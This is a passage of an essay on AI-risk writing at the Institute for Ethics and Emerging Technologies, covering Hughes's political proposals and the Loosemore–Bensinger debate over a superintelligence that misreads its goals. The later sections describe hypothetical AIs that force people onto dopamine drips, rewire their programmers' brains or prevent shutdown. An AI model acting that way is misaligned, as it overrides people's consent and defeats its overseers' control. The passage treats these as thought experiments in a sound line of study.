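# How the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies wrote about AI risk under Kris Notaro

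## The institute, its politics and Notaro's role

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is a small American think tank that supports technological progress under democratic control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes founded it in 2004, and Hughes still directs it. Kris Notaro was its managing director from October 2012 to May 2015. In those years, discussion of AI risk, the worry that very capable machines might do catastrophic harm, spread from mailing lists and specialist conferences to newspapers, partly because of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Writers linked to the institute joined the debate, some of them in response to Bostrom.

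A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, so even the best chess program does not qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Friendly AI is the project of designing an AI's goals so that it stays benevolent as it grows more capable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in the early 2000s.

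### A small staff and many writers

The institute was incorporated as a non-profit in 2004, though some accounts, including FUTURES Podcast's *Moral Enhancement Technologies w/ James Hughes*, say it was founded in 2005. Bostrom and Hughes also had leading roles in the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind, for instance by slowing ageing or improving memory. The association campaigned for this, while the institute took on the more academic work.

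IEET's *2023 Progress Report 2024 Plans* (2024) describes the institute's purpose as studying and debating a handful of questions, including which technologies will matter most in this century, which policies would bring the best results, and how far the past is a guide and how much accelerating change to expect. Much of the dispute over superintelligence depends on that last question. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, rather than in a sudden leap, can imagine legislatures keeping up with it. The institute lists the question for debate without answering it.

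Most of the people who took part in the debates were fellows, who accept an appointment and support the institute's mission but are otherwise free to hold their own views. Not all of them call themselves transhumanists. IEET today lists twenty-five fellows and two senior fellows, including Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety; David Pearce, a utilitarian philosopher who wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life; the New York bioethicist Arthur Caplan; the media critic Douglas Rushkoff; and the satellite entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. The membership will have been somewhat different from 2012 to 2015. Still, it is hard to think of a claim about AI that all of these people would accept, so a fellow's essay is weak evidence of the institute's position.

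According to IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology*, an undated statement of its outlook, people attached to the institute have produced thousands of opinion pieces, papers and chapters since 2004, and its website has been one of the places where it publicised them. Outside contributors also wrote for the site. In *Occupy All Streets*, Keith (2011) urged transhumanists to note how the Occupy Wall Street protests differed from the movements of the previous century. The piece ran under the heading "Ethical Technology", as did posts by Hughes, the executive director. But the site listed Keith under "Contributors" and Hughes under "Staff". These labels are the quickest way to tell a guest from an officer of the institute, though neither makes an essay institute policy.

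The institute's journal was separate from all this and had its own editors. It began in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2004, and is now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. Unlike the blog, it is peer reviewed. IEET says that internal and external reviewers read every submission of sufficient quality, and that the journal has historically accepted about a quarter of what it receives. The institute's list of fellows identifies Russell Blackford, an attorney and philosopher, as editor-in-chief. Other accounts give that title to the philosopher Mark Walker, presumably for a different period, and IEET's *Board of Directors* lists him on both the journal's editorial board and the institute's own board. Hughes has served as associate editor. Notaro is not named among the editors, so other people decided which articles the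 journal published during his tenure.

### Technoprogressivism and its rivals

The institute calls its politics technoprogressivism, the view that human emancipation requires both technological progress and democracy. In its statement of ideology, the institute argues that new technologies can free people if democratic institutions regulate them openly for safety and efficacy, and if everyone then gets access on fair terms. A life-extending drug that passed every safety trial but was available only to billionaires would fail the second condition.

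An early and fuller version came from Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who was a fellow of the institute from 2004 to 2008 and later became a critic of futurology. Carrico (2005), in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, argued that technical and social progress depend on each other: technical advance is not progress unless its costs, risks and benefits are shared more fairly, and fairness, education and a culture of rights cannot cope with the problems of a technological society unless science also advances. Carrico therefore called for a basic income paid to every citizen for life, universal health care with a grant towards consensual modification of one's own body, and a democratic world federation, because planetary problems need a planetary government. These were Carrico's proposals, not the institute's platform, though basic income also remained near the centre of Hughes's politics.

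Hughes had earlier used a narrower label, democratic transhumanism, for a left-leaning politics that supports human enhancement with public regulation and equal access. His 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* made the case for it. The two labels overlap heavily, but a trade unionist or a disability campaigner can accept "technoprogressive" without first taking a view on much longer lifespans. Hughes wanted such allies. In *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014), IEET's abstract for a talk that November, he proposed that progressive transhumanists join forces with other progressive movements, and said he would sketch an agenda to "counter the hegemony of billionaires, neoreactionaries, and corporations within the transhumanist movement". (Neoreactionaries are a loose online movement that rejects democracy.) The Technoprogressive Declaration, which a transhumanist conference produced that same month,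 was part of this effort.

The opponents inside the movement were chiefly libertarian transhumanists, who want the same enhancements but would leave their development and sale to markets and their use to individual choice, with little state involvement. On the podcast Review the Future, Hughes presented technoprogressivism as the left-wing counterpart to this louder libertarian wing and discussed how to win over an American left that had grown suspicious of technology, sometimes with reason. The futurist Leonhard commissioned a transcript after hearing the interview (Leonhard, 2015, *Great Podcast*). Hughes still placed his politics in the same left-wing tradition after Notaro had left. *Technoprogressivism Under Trump* (Hughes, 2016) defines technoprogressivism as applying "Left Enlightenment values" to the politics of technology, with reason and science as both the best way to know things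 and an engine of progress.

Some people outside the movement objected to enhancement as such. Carrico called them bioconservatives and noted that they come from both ends of politics, including religious conservatism and deep ecology, and tend to defend "the natural" as a moral category. Wesley J. Smith, a conservative lawyer and one such critic, attacked the institute's campaign for the legal personhood of animals, arguing that humans are exceptional and that raising the status of animals may lower that of people.

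Carrico argued that the free-marketeers and the bioconservatives resemble each other. Bioconservatives treat the unmodified body as natural and therefore beyond question, and free-market technophiles treat the market the same way. In Carrico's view, both protect whoever already holds power by taking decisions away from the people affected. This is unfair to some libertarians, who defend markets by their results and not as natural, but it explains why technoprogressives would later be quick to ask who owned the AI projects. In a founding text of technoprogressivism, Carrico also counted "strong artificial intelligence", a machine with a general mind like a human's, among the idealised, non-existent devices that such technophiles were enthusiastic about.

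The institute itself was less dismissive. In 2006 it started a programme called "Securing the Future", on threats to civilisation and global remedies for them. Its statement of ideology does take a position on how new technology will affect people, but the position is about jobs. The institute believes that "this time is different", that this century's technologies will sharply reduce the demand for human labour of all kinds, and that reform must make the resulting unemployment "a boon for all". The technoprogressive method applies most easily to problems like this, where a technology brings a gain and the political problem is how to share it.

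Superintelligence fits the method less well. "Regulated for safety and efficacy" is the language of drug approval, where a regulator runs trials, allows the product on to the market and withdraws it if patients fall ill, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to withdraw the product. It is also not obvious what equal access to a superintelligence would mean, or whether anyone should want it while the machine might be dangerous. But engineers who solved the Friendly AI problem would still have to decide whose idea of benevolence to build in, without having been elected, and technoprogressives had something to say about that. The institute's writers are still working out how the doctrine applies. In a newsletter, IEET (2026) pointed readers to Senator Bernie Sanders's forum on the existential threat of AI and asked whether a moratorium on data centres is technoprogressive.

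### Kris Notaro as managing director

Notaro became managing director in early October 2012, when Hank Pellissier stepped down. IEET (2015) announced on 28 September 2015 that Notaro had served until May of that year and was now an affiliate scholar. The next managing director, Steven Umbrello, started in April 2016, so a list that gives only starting dates makes it look as if Notaro stayed until then. The post was therefore either vacant or held by someone else for most of a year, and essays that the site published in that interval do not belong to the Notaro period.

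In the same notice, the institute described Notaro's academic concentration as consciousness studies and the philosophy of mind, in relation to technoprogressive politics. It added that he followed advances in neuroscience and the debate over how the brain gives rise to the mind. These interests bear on one question about AI, whether a machine could have experiences and so deserve moral consideration. AI risk is a separate question, because a capable enough system with the wrong goals could be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. Notaro's field therefore doesn't show whether he thought Bostrom was right.

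Searches by name found no essay or interview in which Notaro discusses AI, machine consciousness or politics, but search engines cover only part of the institute's old site, so such pieces may exist. There is also no public description of what the managing director did on the site. Notaro may have commissioned and edited essays, posted what others had chosen, or spent most of his time on conferences and correspondence. The institute's small size suggests the first, but that is only a guess, so it would be wrong to credit or blame him for the site's choice of essays on AI.

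Notaro's name is attached to one event, a conference called Personhood Beyond the Human, which the institute held at Yale in December 2013 with three Yale groups, including the university's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. In its account of the meeting, IEET named its team there as George Dvorsky, James Hughes and Kris Notaro, but did not say what each of them did. IEET reported that the philosopher Peter Singer opened the conference with an address titled "Who is a person? A Non-Speciesist Answer". The novelist David Brin closed it with a case for "uplift", the deliberate raising of animals to higher intelligence, which annoyed a number of those present.

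The conference was mainly about great apes, whales, dolphins and elephants, but Chopra (2013), in *The Personhood Beyond the Human Conference*, also announced a Sunday afternoon talk on artificial personhood. AI came up there as a possible holder of rights, as chimpanzees did. This is Notaro's closest connection to the subject of AI in the surviving evidence.

AI was only one of the institute's subjects. In 2014 it led or co-sponsored five conferences, including two in Piedmont, California: one in April on the future of love, sex, marriage and beauty, and one in June on global existential risks. Notaro was in the post when Bostrom's book came out that summer and when the declaration followed in November.

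## Hughes's political account of AI risk and the 2014 declaration

James Hughes had worked out most of his position on AI five years before Notaro took his post. In September 2007 he spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, a conference held by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which ran the Friendly AI project. Many in the audience were singularitarians, who expect AI to improve itself rapidly to superintelligence and want to shape how that happens. Hughes told them they were neglecting politics.

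Hughes (2007) began *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, the transcript posted on IEET's site that November, by agreeing with the singularitarians that self-willed machine minds more capable than humans were "very likely in the coming fifty years" and would probably be dangerous. He admitted that he had believed such minds were coming since he was about twelve and had no calculations to support this. The danger was that a machine might develop intentions contrary to ours, or magnify the malice and stupidity of the people who designed or controlled it.

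Hughes also made the sociologist's argument that organisations are already a kind of greater-than-human intelligence because they have memory, intentions and boundaries, though some only reach the level of a cockroach. This helps to explain why he wanted to govern machines much as people govern organisations, through law, licences and inspection.

### Five proposals

Hughes wanted designers to make machines able to recognise human sentience and perhaps to feel empathy for it. He did not expect these abilities to arise on their own. His family had kept a gecko for ten years, and he had never felt any communication with it, although he reckoned they shared 60% of their DNA. A machine mind, he thought, would be stranger still. It might not even share our sense of time, and if it looked for the most intelligent thing on Earth to talk to, it might pick the New York Stock Exchange. Hughes conceded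 that machine minds would probably evolve beyond human emotions, so empathy could only be a first line of defence.

He therefore also called for public detection of self-willed software and defences against it, building on the networks that already track computer viruses. His example was the Storm Worm, which was in the news that week. This malicious software had taken over as many as two million computers, and when security researchers probed it, the infected machines flooded them with traffic to knock them offline. Nobody thought the worm was intelligent, but Hughes argued that rats and bacteria cause plenty of trouble without being very intelligent either. He reminded the audience that some forty countries had already agreed, in the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, to restrict trade in certain software and supercomputers. But he warned that the police would need powerful AI of their own,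 and might control it about as well as a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield.

The third proposal was human enhancement. If people improved their own minds with drugs and implants, they might keep up with machines in the economy and in a conflict. The idea came from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who first proposed the Singularity, and it has the advantage that we know roughly how humans think. Hughes later lost confidence in at least the economic half. In *Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?*, published in a special issue of the institute's journal, Hughes (2014) judged that education, drugs and brain machines were all unlikely to keep most humans ahead of machines. If enhancement cannot keep people in work, it is hard to see why it would protect them in a conflict.

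His fourth proposal was for a social wage, an income for everyone funded by what the robots produce. In 2007 Hughes expected machines to displace most human occupations by mid-century, whether or not the machines were conscious. He joked that only sex work, psychiatry and writing poetry would remain. He also thought that people with no stake in automation might turn against the robots, and that a social wage would help prevent this.

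Finally, Hughes wanted rights and licences for machine minds. He argued that a machine able to understand and obey the obligations of a democratic society should be free to own property and vote, because otherwise humans would be reinventing slavery. Machines would need a licence for dangerous abilities, as people do to drive a car. He thought that only accountable democratic governments should own the AI equivalent of a bomb, and that some technologies might have to be banned. He did not address the obvious problem that a machine voter could quickly make enough copies of itself to decide an election.

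Hughes saw that the rights proposal also conflicts with Friendly AI. If a machine is a person, then building it to always put human interests before its own is a kind of shackle. He compared this to forcing every racist through re-education, and left the question open.

### Why not leave it to the programmers?

Hughes called Friendly AI "a good project", but he expected it mainly to teach us how to make friendly human beings. One of his doubts was about which ethics to build in. Most people would press a button to divert a train from five children towards one, but would refuse to push a fat man off a bridge to stop the same train. A perfectly utilitarian machine would push him. Hughes did not want to stand next to such a machine on a bridge, and he did not much like the idea of a machine that could never lie either.

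He also argued that motives can drift, or that someone can edit them. He showed a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" that it will kill nobody that day, then goes off to edit the entry. Defenders of Friendly AI can reasonably answer that an agent that wants to keep its promises has a reason to preserve that desire, since it would keep fewer promises without it. But this answer covers only deliberate changes the machine makes to itself, not accidental changes or changes made by an owner, who is subject to the law.

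Hughes's broadest objection was to what he saw as millennialism, the expectation of a sudden event that transforms the world, which he thought biased people's judgement. In his view, Singularitarians admitted that the outcome might be apocalyptic yet still wanted to proceed at full speed, trusting a friendly machine to save everyone. He compared this with nuclear war, which he considered a reasonable worry. People who take that risk seriously, he argued, work on arms control, diplomacy and international policing rather than counting on "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab.

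Hughes (2008) argued in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, that millennialist habits of mind lead people to overestimate some catastrophic risks and underestimate others, and can make them fatalistic. His tone was sharper in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, published in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, where Hughes (2012) described the Singularity Institute's work as a form of "magical thinking". He summarised the singularitarian view as the belief that governments are "too slow and stupid" to avert a catastrophe, so that only a few computer scientists writing "friendliness code" can make a difference. He also noted that the institute's principal backer was the billionaire Peter Thiel, whom he called an anarcho-capitalist.

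Hughes opposed a technocratic framing of AI risk, which treats it as a problem for technical experts to solve and leaves out politics. His comparison with arms control is a stronger argument than his charge of millennialism, because a belief can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. In making the comparison, he grants that the danger may be real and asks why anyone would leave a danger of that size to volunteers.

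### The problem of speed

In the 2007 talk, Hughes raised the Singularitarians' reply that AIs will "bootstrap themselves into godhood in 3.5 seconds". A parliament needs months to pass a law, and a good detection network is useless if the humans watching it have no time to act. Human enhancement would not help either, since software is much easier to modify than a brain. If self-improvement is that fast, the outcome depends on the code the machine starts with, and the people who write that code matter more than any institution.

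"Well, okay, maybe," Hughes answered. If so, he said, people should talk about how to prevent it. If not, they might keep human brains in control of whatever they built, and be glad that progress had so far come in limited machines that nobody has to argue with. This brief answer is better than it looks, because even a very fast take-off needs a laboratory, computers and money beforehand, and a state can license or forbid those at its usual slow pace. But governments would have to act before they had seen the danger, which they are not good at.

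Hughes gave a different answer in July 2013, when Notaro was managing director. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) wrote that people overestimate the likelihood of a "hard take-off", a leap to superintelligence too quick for anyone to intervene, because of the millennialist beliefs around the Singularity. He thought a gradual build-up of social effects was far more likely, and easier to control democratically. This is a step back from his 2007 answer, because it offers a reason why people might exaggerate the speed of AI progress but no evidence about the speed itself, and it makes the case for politics depend on progress being slow.

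In the same essay, Hughes was more honest than most political writers on AI about the harm that controlling it might do. He asked whether technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, given that similar efforts against weapons of mass destruction had led to the invasion of Iraq. He also asked about off-switches on the internet, which might contain a dangerous AI but would also help governments like China's repress their citizens. He answered neither question. He reported that every group in a survey of the institute's audience wanted the institute to give global catastrophic risks a higher priority.

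### The Technoprogressive Declaration

The next year, a caucus at the Transvision conference in Paris had a chance to turn some of this into a common programme. As Hughes (2014) explained in *Technoprogressive Declaration*, the caucus drafted the declaration, which is about a page long, that November. It consisted of members of Technoprog, the French transhumanist association; Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism; David Wood of the London Futurists; and Hughes. Twyman (2014), in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, recalled a salon-style meeting on the Friday night.

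The 2014 declaration counts as more than Hughes's personal opinion because the institute signed it. IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (January 2015) lists the institute among the signatory organisations and "Kris Notaro, Managing Director" among the individuals. His signature ties him to a position on AI more directly than the Yale conference on personhood does, though it is not evidence that he helped write the declaration. Bostrom's name is not on the list, but he may simply not have been asked to sign.

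The declaration mentions artificial intelligence once, in a sentence about work. The drafters wrote that AI, robotics and other technologies "increasingly destroy more jobs than they create", and that the economic system therefore needs radical reform. They wanted everyone to have a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong access to education, and nobody to have to work to live. Most of the declaration covers other subjects, including alliances with trade unions, disability campaigners, drug law reformers and others, and much more public money for anti-ageing research.

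Hughes (2014) had made the argument behind that sentence in February, in an essay for the institute's journal titled "A Strategic Opening for a Basic Income Guarantee". Economists usually expect new technology to create as many jobs as it destroys, because cheaper goods raise demand and new machines need people to build and service them. Hughes replied that far fewer people maintain automated industries than lose their jobs to them, and that owners were putting their profits into more automation. He had little faith in laws to protect jobs, because he expected voters to tire of paying extra for worse service from humans. He also expected little from job-sharing and shorter hours, noting that overall employment fell when France adopted a 35-hour week in 2000. He therefore proposed a basic income, funded from taxes and public ownership of wealth, and hoped the coming fight over pensions would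 create an opening for it. He thought some conservatives might support the idea until they saw how much wealth the state would have to take.

The evidence of late 2026 supports the declaration's sentence on jobs only in part. It still looks premature as a claim about the whole economy, though it looks much more plausible for young office workers than it did in 2014. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported for Axios on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, mostly because employers were not hiring, and AI was one possible cause. But the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. New graduates may be feeling the change first. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau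 working paper, found that employment among those most exposed to AI was initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations up to 2025 and found slower wage growth where workers used AI most, but no detectable loss of jobs. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the US could create more jobs than automation replaces over the next decade, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation.

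In a single line on rights, the drafters wanted to expand rights to "all persons, human or not", without explaining who counts as a person. A chimpanzee or a machine might qualify. Under Hughes's 2007 test, the ability to understand and obey the obligations of a democratic society, some machines would qualify but no chimpanzee would, so machine rights and chimpanzee rights need different arguments. Supporters of either cause could sign the declaration because its wording was vague.

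The drafters proposed joining the movements already working to reduce existential risk and teaching them about "emerging threats they don't yet take seriously". They presumably had peace and environmental campaigners in mind, since groups like the Singularity Institute had taken AI seriously for years. They added that technology could help reduce the risks and that transnational cooperation could meet them. They named no treaty, inspectorate or other mechanism, and did not mention AI as a threat.

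This is much less detailed than what Hughes had already published. It leaves out the detection networks, the licences and the ban, as well as the hard questions of 2013 about police action. The format may partly explain this, since four groups wrote the text together and a declaration is usually less detailed than a policy paper. But the drafters were specific about income, where they knew what they wanted. The only statement on AI that the institute formally signed in 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out, was about unemployment.

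### Hughes and the institute since 2024

Hughes has since become more careful in his claims about jobs. In his 2014 essay, he treated the falling share of Americans in work as one sign of technological unemployment, though he acknowledged that some of the fall came from baby boomers retiring. In a later interview with Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda (2024), *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, he attributed most or all of the decline since 2000 to ageing. He said that people who predict technological unemployment have "been wrong quite often". He still believed it was coming, but now stressed that a basic income makes sense without it. He argued that even paying every American a dollar a month would be worthwhile, because the government could then raise the payment quickly in a crisis. He was wary of special taxes on industries that displace workers, and asked whether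 anyone would have wanted to tax plough-makers. He still supported machine rights, and wanted equal rights for every creature, "whether they are in silicon or biology".

The institute's proposals on AI itself have become more concrete. Hughes wrote IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* after Donald Trump's return to power, and reprinted the 2014 declaration at the end of it. He called the European Union's AI regulations a good start and wanted experiments with public ownership of the most powerful models, or with running them as public utilities. He argued that because billions of people had produced the material that went into language models, they deserved a say in how the models work and a share of the profits. He also wrote that AI risk, along with biological and nuclear weapons, made stronger transnational institutions necessary, but he again did not design one. In the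 same essay, he listed artificial general intelligence among the "moonshot opportunities" that governments might pursue. The two aims may be compatible, but a public programme to build such a machine would need safeguards that the essay leaves out.

The concern with fascism goes back to 2016, when Trump first won the presidency. That year Hughes proposed a popular front against "fascist technophiles", among whom he counted Thiel, and proposed leaving the regulation of dangerous technologies until the far right had receded. That delay would be hard to defend if the technology advanced in the meantime. In June 2025 IEET published "Democracy in Danger: The Creeping Entanglement of AI and Fascism" in its newsletter.

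Hughes gave a talk on "AI fascism" in the spring of 2026. According to IEET's summary, he argued that the technologies that help authoritarian governments could also make democracy more participatory, as Taiwan's online deliberation platforms have tried to do. He proposed redistributing wealth to stop the rich from capturing the tools, and "universal basic compute", a guaranteed share of computing power for everyone. He also welcomed government by algorithm because he considered algorithms "more fixable" than biased human institutions. In 2007 he had distrusted Friendly AI partly because a machine's motives would be easy to edit, but he now saw that as an advantage, provided that the public did the editing.

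On 30 May 2026 Hughes returned to extinction at a live recording of *Prosthetic Gods*, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Nir Eisikovits. Long Now Boston, which hosted the event, reports in *AI and existential risk* (2026) that the two men swapped their usual roles. Hughes, normally the optimist, argued that AI might end the human race, and Eisikovits argued against him. Some of what Hughes said may therefore have been for the sake of argument. But the podcast's own notes, *Live from Cambridge*, also describe him as taking catastrophic outcomes seriously, even from systems without consciousness or much agency.

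Hughes's argument that night was close to the one he had made in 2007. He said that AIs are sociotechnical systems and reflect the interests of the corporations and other groups behind them. He also said that a tool as powerful as a nuclear weapon is dangerous in anyone's hands, whether or not it "wakes up". He had once thought singularitarians exaggerated how fast AI would improve itself, but he now spoke of systems that had already begun to do so. Eisikovits replied that people overrate raw intelligence and that a catastrophe still needs "boots on the ground". He said that out of a hundred minutes of worrying, he would spend ninety-nine on nuclear weapons and the last one eating peanuts.

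## Loosemore's essay on whether a superintelligence would misread its goals

Hughes accepted that AI might be dangerous and argued about who should control it. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, disputed a common reason for thinking it dangerous. In "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", an essay on the institute's site, he argued that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would not misunderstand an instruction to make people happy.

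Loosemore's essay responded to "Moral Machines", psychologist Gary Marcus's November 2012 article on the *New Yorker*'s website. It probably came out within weeks of Marcus's article, and its best-known critic answered it in 2013, so it dates from Notaro's time as managing director. Most of the argument that followed took place on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. It is unclear whether the institute's site also ran a reply.

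### The dopamine drip

Marcus warned that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Like a genie that takes wishes literally, the computer would do what it was told rather than what people wanted.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Loosemore (2014) set out the full case against this story and others like it. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, had imagined a superintelligence that rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces, grows powerful, and tiles the galaxy with microscopic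 smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected that this AI could control a galaxy but could not tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore thought this objection was reasonable and tried to turn it into a proper argument.

It goes roughly like this:

1. The AI is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. An AI that intelligent knows its own reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, its knowledge goes out of date and its probabilities contain errors. It also has to cut long searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop.
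3. Its programmers tell it that the drip is the opposite of what they meant, and that a design error must have led it there.
4. The AI goes ahead anyway, as if its conclusion could not be mistaken.

Loosemore's name for this refusal to reconsider was the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that knows it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible contradicts itself, and he could not believe that any coherent intelligence would tolerate such a glaring contradiction. He predicted that such an AI would notice the fault and redesign itself to be safer. He therefore considered the scenarios extremely implausible and wanted AI researchers to repudiate them.

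Loosemore blamed the scenarios on a type of design he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores what it knows as statements about the world, reasons from them by rules, and scores each possible state of the world by how desirable it is. For each action it could take, it multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the action with the highest total. Nobody had built such a machine with anything like general human ability, so he thought it rash to call any of its behaviour inevitable.

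Loosemore's main evidence that anyone believed in the doctrine was a "Golem Genie" that Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had described, a very powerful being that recognises only precise rules and violates common sense. This is weaker evidence than he supposed, because a literal-minded AI could doubt any of its beliefs without doubting its instructions, just as a clerk can apply a rule to the letter while being quite unsure of the facts.

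Loosemore also argued that programmers could add "checking code", which would compare the AI's plans with what they said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, then pointed out that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might do it by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper for LessWrong, Loosemore asked why the AI would not check with the programmers before rewiring them. He suspected that Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, a machine that puts efficiency above everything else, though its designers could just as easily rank it near the bottom.

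He had a point, because a rule to ask first is harder to cheat than a rule to end up with contented programmers. But programmers could still write the rule badly. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier story by Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. It has a regret button, and it avoids any future in which the user presses that button. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user just as he reaches for the button, so he never presses it, and the safeguard fails to protect him even though it works exactly as written.

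### Many weak constraints

Loosemore's alternative was a "swarm relaxation intelligence". In such a system, large numbers of small elements, many of which mean nothing on their own, keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, rather than serving a master goal. A constraint is weak if the system can override it when enough others conflict with it. Someone reading a smudged word does something similar. The shapes of the letters, the neighbouring words and the sense of the sentence each favour certain readings, and the reader settles on the one that fits best overall.

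Loosemore wanted the machine's motives to work this way too. A plan to force people on to a drip would clash with what they say they want, with the idea of consent, and with much of what humans have written about happiness. An error in one of these constraints would not matter much, because the others would still count against the plan. In a design with a single explicit goal, one bad definition can ruin everything. As proof that the approach could work, he cited the world's population of about seven billion humans, whom he regarded as swarm relaxation intelligences.

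The idea came from connectionism, the tradition in psychology and computing that produced neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks, so in that respect AI has followed Loosemore's approach more than the logicians'. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet built a complete general intelligence on his principles.

Readers pressed Loosemore for details in the comments on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He explained that the AI would check whether a plan gave people a choice or forced something on them. If the plan used force, the AI would survey a sample of people first. One commenter wondered how the designers would find the concept of force in a mind whose concepts might differ from ours, and whether that concept would cover psychological manipulation by text alone. Loosemore answered that it would cover manipulation automatically, because manipulation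 involves deception, which is tied to harm, which is tied to unfriendliness.

That is a plausible account of how a machine might understand manipulation, but it doesn't explain why the machine would object to it. Another commenter observed that some humans will kill a person for being in the way, and their minds are also full of weak constraints. The design may protect against a single mistake by the programmer, but it does not by itself give the machine good values.

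Loosemore kept most of the design secret because, he said in the same discussion, the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it very powerful. If he was right about the power, this was a responsible decision, but it also meant that nobody else could check his claims about safety.

### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered the original essay in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", a LessWrong post. He began with a parody in which people simply tell an AI to be friendly. If the AI can't understand them, it is too stupid to hurt anyone, and if it can understand them, making it obey is easy, so Friendly AI is not a problem. The parody leaves out the possibility that an AI understands what people meant but has no desire to do it.

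Bensinger argued that understanding an intention does not make a system act on it. A superintelligence would be able to predict what its makers want, perhaps better than they could, because accurate predictions about people are useful for almost any purpose. But whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its goals, which its makers have to set before it is superintelligent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals.

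Bensinger argued that programmers could not simply tell a young AI to adopt the right values once it was clever enough to work them out, because they would have to write that instruction into the machine too. They would need to specify what counts as the right values, or as following an instruction, while neither they nor the machine fully understood the matter. If their specification was slightly off, the mature AI would see the mistake but have no reason to correct it. If they found code that reliably made an AI care about what they meant, they would already have solved the Friendly AI problem.

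This weakens Loosemore's prediction that a badly designed AI would repair itself. A machine needs some standard for what counts as a fault. An AI whose only goal is to raise measured happiness has reason to fix an error that lowers it. It might even rebuild its reasoning with weak constraints throughout, as Loosemore proposes, and use the better reasoning to put people on drips more efficiently.

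Loosemore complained that the doomsday writers' account was inconsistent. They described a machine that was absurdly incoherent about human happiness but brilliant at everything else, including stopping anyone from switching it off. He thought they should explain why it would fail so badly at one subtle task and pass all the others. He protested that Bensinger had answered an argument he never made. He said he had not claimed that an AI too dumb to understand an order to be friendly must be too dumb to be dangerous, or proposed to make AI safe by giving it orders in English.

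Loosemore then tried to restate the argument so that nobody could misread it. An AI tells its makers that it aims at a certain class of results, X, and they agree that its goal code matches the description. One day the code recommends an action that violates every feature of X. Loosemore stipulated that checking for such a conflict is part of the goal itself, so the AI wants to check as much as it wants anything else. A commenter replied that the goal had always been something else, Z, which the AI had described badly or dishonestly, and that the shocking action served Z very well. Loosemore agreed that this made sense but said it was different from the scenario he was attacking, in which the AI sincerely believes that it is making people happy.

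The MIRI passage Loosemore quoted gives some basis for his reading. It begins with "a machine successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity", which does sound like a sincere nanny. But the example that follows is a machine programmed to maximise happiness, which is a different goal, because something can make a person happier even if it is not good for them and they have refused it. Muehlhauser had treated the two goals as one, so Loosemore and Bensinger could each find their own version of the scenario in the passage.

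Some readers of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* put the disagreement more clearly than Loosemore or Yudkowsky did. One wrote that Yudkowsky too would think the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility crazy, because the AI he feared would listen to the protests, believe them and carry on. Another suggested that the problem was "goal infallibility", meaning that the AI may doubt any of its conclusions about the world but has no way to conclude that its goal is wrong. A third recalled the mathematician George Dantzig, who asked a computer for an ideal weight-loss diet and got a recommendation that included 500 gallons of vinegar. The computer had solved the problem as he had written it. His wife, Anne, could laugh at the recipe, but people may not get to inspect a plan before a machine carries it out.

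### Two plans and two scores

To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose an AI is choosing between two plans. It can predict perfectly how happy each plan would make people, as measured by a brain scanner, and how well each plan fits what the AI's makers intended. Both are scored from 0 to 100.

| Plan | Measured happiness | Fit with the makers' intention |
|---|---:|---:|
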